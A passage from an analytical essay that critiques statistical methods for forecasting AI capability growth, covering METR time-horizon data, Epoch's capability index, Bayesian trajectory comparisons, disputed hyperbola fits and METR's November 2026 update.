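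In the earlier example, curve A wins on ten models and curve B on five, always by the same margin. Dropping any one of A's wins leaves A ahead by nine to five, so B would never enter the set, although the test of equal accuracy gave a $p$-value of nearly 0.2. Even a lead of eight to seven would keep B out, because dropping one model could at worst produce a tie. Epoch's real check is less rigid, since dropping a model also changes the fitted curves. Still, a curve outside the set may be about as good as the winner.

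Even so, several accelerating curves did well on each measure, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a growth rate. The check tends to exclude too many curves, so even more are probably consistent with the data.

### A split chosen with hindsight

The first cutoffs for the ECI and for METR's horizons came before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. No forecaster in June 2024 would have put a separate line for reasoning models on the list of candidate curves, and there were no such models to fit it to. An expanding window keeps later scores out of the fit, but the person who chooses the curves can still see them.

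The winning curve also uses information about which future models will be reasoning models. Epoch acknowledges that the division between reasoning and non-reasoning models isn't clean. The piecewise line offers a fairer comparison because its break is estimated only from the data available at each cutoff. The estimated breaks don't quite match the arrival of reasoning models, though. Epoch puts the break in the ECI at April 2024, five months before o1-preview. On METR's data, repeatedly dropping a fifth of the points and refitting puts half of the estimated breaks between late February and early May 2024.

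There is still some case for the split, because expanding windows penalize its extra parameters. If reasoning models arrive at equal intervals and each score has noise variance $\sigma^2$, a line through the first two predicts the third with an expected squared error of $6\sigma^2$. The error for the next model falls to $2.5\sigma^2$ when the line is fitted to four models and $1.6\sigma^2$ when it is fitted to eight. On the ECI, with $\sigma = 2$ points, the typical misses are 4.9, 3.2 and 2.5 points. A small or imaginary change of pace would rarely improve predictions enough to offset the error added by fitting a separate line to so few models.

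Almost every frontier model now reasons before it answers, so for a forecast made today, separating reasoning models from the rest amounts to fitting a straight line to recent models and ignoring older ones. A forecaster can test that rule against a line through all the data without labeling which models reason.

### What the missing weights do

Unweighted least squares treats every horizon estimate as equally precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.64 in natural log units, compared with 0.35 for a model whose interval is a factor of two either way. Inverse-variance weights would give Opus 4.6 less than a third of the other model's weight.

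An error in the newest model's horizon matters most for curves that can bend. METR's enlarged suite had 11 records in January. With 11 models equally spaced in time, overestimating the newest horizon by one doubling raises a fitted straight line by 0.32 doublings at that date and a fitted quadratic by 0.58. One lucky result at the end can therefore look like acceleration and distort the forecast for the next model.

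The scoring has the same weakness, because expanding windows score only later models, which have the widest error bars. Even a correct curve would have an expected squared error of 0.41 on a model measured as imprecisely as Opus 4.6, compared with 0.13 on the more precisely measured one, so the models with the noisiest measurements can dominate the comparison.

Weighting is not clearly an improvement, however, because it would reduce the influence of the models that carry the information about recent acceleration. If the curve has the wrong form, it would also change which curve counts as best. Weighting would not remove errors that affect all recent models together, either. In March 2026, for example, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had raised the 50% horizons of recent models by more than those of earlier ones. The correction lowered the recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The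 sensible course is to publish both the weighted and unweighted results and check whether they rank the curves the same way.

### Four trajectories in one Bayesian model

In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted the task results and the trend together, whereas METR fits a trend to finished horizon estimates. Fitting them together carries uncertainty about each AI's ability through to the forecast. In Moss's model, a task's difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it, but also varies randomly, because two tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty.

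Ability then followed one of four trajectories over release dates: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or a curve with a ceiling. Straight-line growth in ability means the horizon grows exponentially, with an estimated doubling time of 4.3 months (95% credible interval 3.7 to 5.1).

Each curve's score was an estimate of its leave-one-out log density, summed over all the results, with higher scores better. The four curves differed by at most about 6 points, and Moss, who gives standard errors alongside the scores, concluded that all four fit equally well. The noise in the comparison matters, because 6 points treated as a plain likelihood ratio would be odds of 400 to 1. Suppose that two curves' predictions differ by three percentage points for results with a true chance near 50%. Over 3,000 independent results, the correct curve would lead by 5.4 points on average, with a standard deviation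 of 3.3. The real results are not independent, since the same AI models and families of tasks recur, so the standard deviation would be larger and a lead of 6 could easily be chance.

The choice of what to hold out is a bigger limitation. Leave-one-out here removes a single result but keeps the same AI's results on all the other tasks in the fit. Those results are largely enough to estimate the AI's ability, whichever trajectory it belongs to. The score therefore mostly measures how well the model predicts a known AI's result on another task, and is a poor measure of how well it predicts the next AI. Holding out every result from some AIs, preferably all those released after a certain date, would test the trajectories much more directly.

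The forecasts below are 95% credible intervals for the date when the 50% horizon reaches each length. Moss included a length of 125 years because some forecasters use it as the point at which AI can take over coding.

| Trajectory | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | March 2028 to May 2029 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | March 2027 to October 2028 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
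| Power law | May 2027 to January 2029 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

For the 125-year mark, the linear and quadratic intervals overlap by only nine months, and their mean dates are two and a half years apart. Each interval is valid only if its trajectory is right, so a reader who takes the linear row as the forecast leaves out most of the uncertainty. The power law can bend either way, and its estimated exponent favoured acceleration over slowing. But the curve with a ceiling had about the same score, so the exponent was not evidence against a ceiling.

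### METR staff's replies

A member of METR's staff objected that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the curves would fit the earlier models badly. The staff member expected a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to do best over the whole period. When Moss refitted all four curves to the combined data from the old and new task suites, the largest difference in score fell to about 3 points. The older models introduced a visible kink that none of the smooth curves followed well. Moss did not fit a line with a break, the obvious candidate, because the computation takes so long.

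Moss and METR also disagreed about the horizon at 80% success. Moss had argued that METR overstates it by about a factor of ten, because METR's figure is for a task of average difficulty for its length and ignores the unusually hard ones. METR's staff replied that they fit their logistic curve to all the tasks of a given length, hard ones included, so its slope already reflects much of the spread in difficulty. For the newest model in the data, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's model gave about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 5 minutes for a randomly chosen task. Moss then withdrew the description of METR's method but still thought a proper estimate has to average over task difficulty explicitly.

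The statistician who works with METR had built a separate Bayesian version that, like Moss's, defined the 80% horizon for a randomly chosen task. It gave horizons about twice METR's for recent models. The results probably differ because Moss's model treats errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. In Moss's tables, switching from an average task to a random one delays the linear trajectory by 20 months, although Moss says the dispute hardly affects the forecasts, shifting them by no more than about a year. The shift does stay within that limit for the quadratic.

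A later analysis partly supports treating the human times as exact, as Moss did. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through METR's calculation, including failed human attempts. The intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The analysis held out no data and did not compare curves. It also could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would be the error most likely to bend the trend.

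### The hyperbola that lost on a fair comparison

In August 2025 a forum post argued that METR's horizons followed a hyperbola,

$$H=\frac{C}{(t_s-t)^q},$$

and were heading for a singularity. With $q=1$, the fitted date was 6 November 2025. With $q=2$ it was 6 May 2026, and with $q=3$ it was 15 November 2026. The hyperbolas had much smaller squared errors than an exponential.

The two fits had minimised different errors, because the author had fitted the hyperbolas to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms. The author had then compared squared errors on the original scale. Ge and colleagues' comparison of a sigmoid with METR's exponential has the same mismatch. A reader reran the analysis with both curves fitted to the horizons, and the exponential had a total error of 0.107, against 0.141 for the hyperbola with $q=2$. The hyperbola also fitted worse when both curves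 were fitted in logarithms. The author accepted the correction and marked the post as wrong.

The corrected result removes the evidence for a hyperbola but provides little evidence for the exponential. The refitted exponential passes one hour on 27 February 2025 and doubles every 137 days, so its horizons are in hours. If the total errors are sums of squared hours, a single miss of 11 minutes could account for the whole difference of 0.034 between them. Nobody held out any models to test the fits, and neither fit allowed for METR's error bars. A double exponential had nearly the same error as the exponential, but its forecast was much steeper.

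In the original post, the hyperbola's error kept falling as $q$ rose, all the way to $q=40$. A hyperbola with a large $q$ is almost an exponential, so this result already pointed to the exponential. The author set these fits aside because exponents in physics are usually close to 1, so the early dates came from that assumption and not from the data.

METR had reached a similar conclusion in March 2025, when an exponential fitted its horizons much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola did, though that comparison was also in-sample. Moss also tried a trajectory with a singularity and found that the data barely moved the singularity's estimated date from its prior. METR's data at that point were not enough to determine whether there was a singularity or when it would occur.

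### A hyperbola from a different definition

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post from 2026, made a more careful case by changing the measure. It defined a model's horizon as the longest task on which the model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. If the log-odds of success are $\alpha+\beta\log_2 t$ for the AI and $\alpha_h+\beta_h\log_2 t$ for people, the two lines cross at

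$$\log_2 H=\frac{\alpha_h-\alpha}{\beta-\beta_h}.$$

GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes, but the model remained more reliable than the human testers on tasks of up to about four and a half hours. Horizons measured by this comparison with humans had doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

The post compared an exponential with a three-parameter hyperbola using Akaike weights, which convert AIC scores into relative support that adds up to 1. For human-relative horizons, the hyperbola had a weight of 0.99. For METR's 50% horizons, the two curves were nearly tied, with 0.45 for the hyperbola and 0.55 for the exponential. The author corrected for small sample size but did not cross-validate, because he or she thought there were too few AI models to make it worth the effort. The calculation also excluded GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the author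 warns that the weights are sensitive to which models are included.

The case for a hyperbola rests mainly on the formula. If the AI's slope keeps approaching the human slope, the denominator goes to zero and the horizon goes to infinity, even if both slopes change smoothly. A hyperbola is then a reasonable description of the measure, but the infinity means only that the AI has become more reliable than these testers at every task length, not that its abilities have exploded. The testers were also an undemanding standard, since their fitted curve has them succeeding at only 22% of 16-hour tasks, and METR thinks they had weak incentives to finish long ones.

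Claude Opus 4.5 shows how unstable the measure is near that point. Its slope was −0.40, against −0.38 for the human testers, and its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released days earlier, had a horizon of 440 minutes. Using the rounded slopes, a gap of 0.03 instead of 0.02 would cut Opus 4.5's horizon to about 110 years. If people could do half of the 16-hour tasks, the horizon would be 36 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 39 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

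A model can get a longer horizon on this measure by failing more of the easy tasks, because those failures flatten its curve and bring its slope closer to the human one. Opus 4.5 had a worse intercept (lower fitted reliability on one-minute tasks) than its recent predecessors, yet it appeared to improve a billionfold. Adding it would probably strengthen the statistical case for a hyperbola, as the author suggests, but nearly all of the extra support would come from one ratio with a denominator near zero.

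### One frontier, several companies

All these curves describe the best available model, whichever company made it. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread, argued in November 2026 that this hides differences between companies. The slope of the frontier ECI roughly doubled in 2024, but the change came from OpenAI's models, not Anthropic's. The slope for Anthropic's models roughly doubled in late 2025, and because they had been improving slightly faster to begin with, they caught up and took over the frontier. On this account, two companies each sped up once, at different times, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. The common cause may be large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

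A made-up example shows how this affects curve fitting. Two companies start at 100 points. Company A improves by 8 points a year for 18 months and by 16 a year after that. Company B improves by 10 a year for three years and by 20 a year after that. B leads for two years, A for the next two and a half, and then B again. The slope of the frontier, which is the higher of the two scores, goes from 10 to 16 to 20. That looks like steady acceleration, although neither company speeds up again after year three. A quadratic through the frontier at the start, at three years and at six years (100, 136 and 190) forecasts 262 for year nine, but the true figure is 250.

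The frontier can accelerate even if every company improves at a constant rate. If each company's progress is a straight line, the frontier follows the highest line at each point in time, so it gets steeper whenever a faster company overtakes a slower one and never gets less steep. An accelerating curve could therefore win a fair test on the frontier without showing that any company is accelerating.

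The competing explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate for Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for METR's broader estimate of capabilities. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the gain, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible readings. Nostalgebraist's explanation also fits a doubling of the slope at one company.

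The two explanations lead to different predictions. If AI is speeding up research, OpenAI's capability scores should accelerate a second time as its agents improve, and so should those of other companies with good agents. If each company gets one speed-up from reasoning, the slope of OpenAI's scores should stay about the same as it has been since 2024. Fitting a separate curve to each company's scores would be a better test than fitting another curve to the frontier, but each company has few models, and the estimates have wide error bars.

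Splitting by company may not go far enough, either. dprkay fitted Anthropic's Opus models on their own and got a slope of 34.8 points a year, while the larger Mythos models were improving by 27 to 29. The two rates can't both continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. dprkay suggests that the Opus models may be catching up by learning from Mythos, in which case their slope includes a temporary gain that forecasters shouldn't extrapolate.

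### METR's November update

On 20 November 2026 METR published new time horizons in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The earlier task suite was no longer reliable above 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons still double roughly every 3.6 months.

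This gives a rare check on forecasts made before the results existed. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. The long-run exponential implied somewhat less than 20 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is about 40 hours. The corrected exponential from the dispute over hyperbolas gives 24 hours for the date of METR's update, while the three hyperbolas had predicted infinite horizons by then.

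The hyperbolas with those early dates were clearly wrong. The long-run exponential looks too slow, but only by about one doubling. That gap is less than two standard deviations if GPT-6 Astra's horizon is as uncertain as Opus 4.6's. A single result isn't enough to choose between a faster exponential and a curve that is still accelerating. The new doubling time of about 110 days doesn't help either, because it falls between METR's January estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

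The new tasks also make the new horizons harder to compare with the old ones. When METR last enlarged its suite, in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the models had not changed. Much longer tasks are also harder to time. METR can rarely pay several people to spend weeks on the same task, so more of the lengths have to be estimated.

Success also depends on the kind of task. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI had raised the same concern about its own result, because the three measures that accelerated consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. A curve that predicts the horizon on such tasks may not describe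 progress on work that requires judgement.

Finally, the relation between task length and difficulty may be different at the top of the scale than lower down. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, for example. They scored their success curves on held-out families of tasks but left release dates out of the model, so they did not test the trend. They point out that nothing guarantees a steady relation between length and difficulty beyond 30 hours, the length of their longest task. If difficulty rises slowly between one week and one month of human work, horizons will rise faster and faster through that range even if ability improves at a constant pace, and an accelerating curve will predict them best. If difficulty rises steeply, the same progress will look like the start of a plateau.
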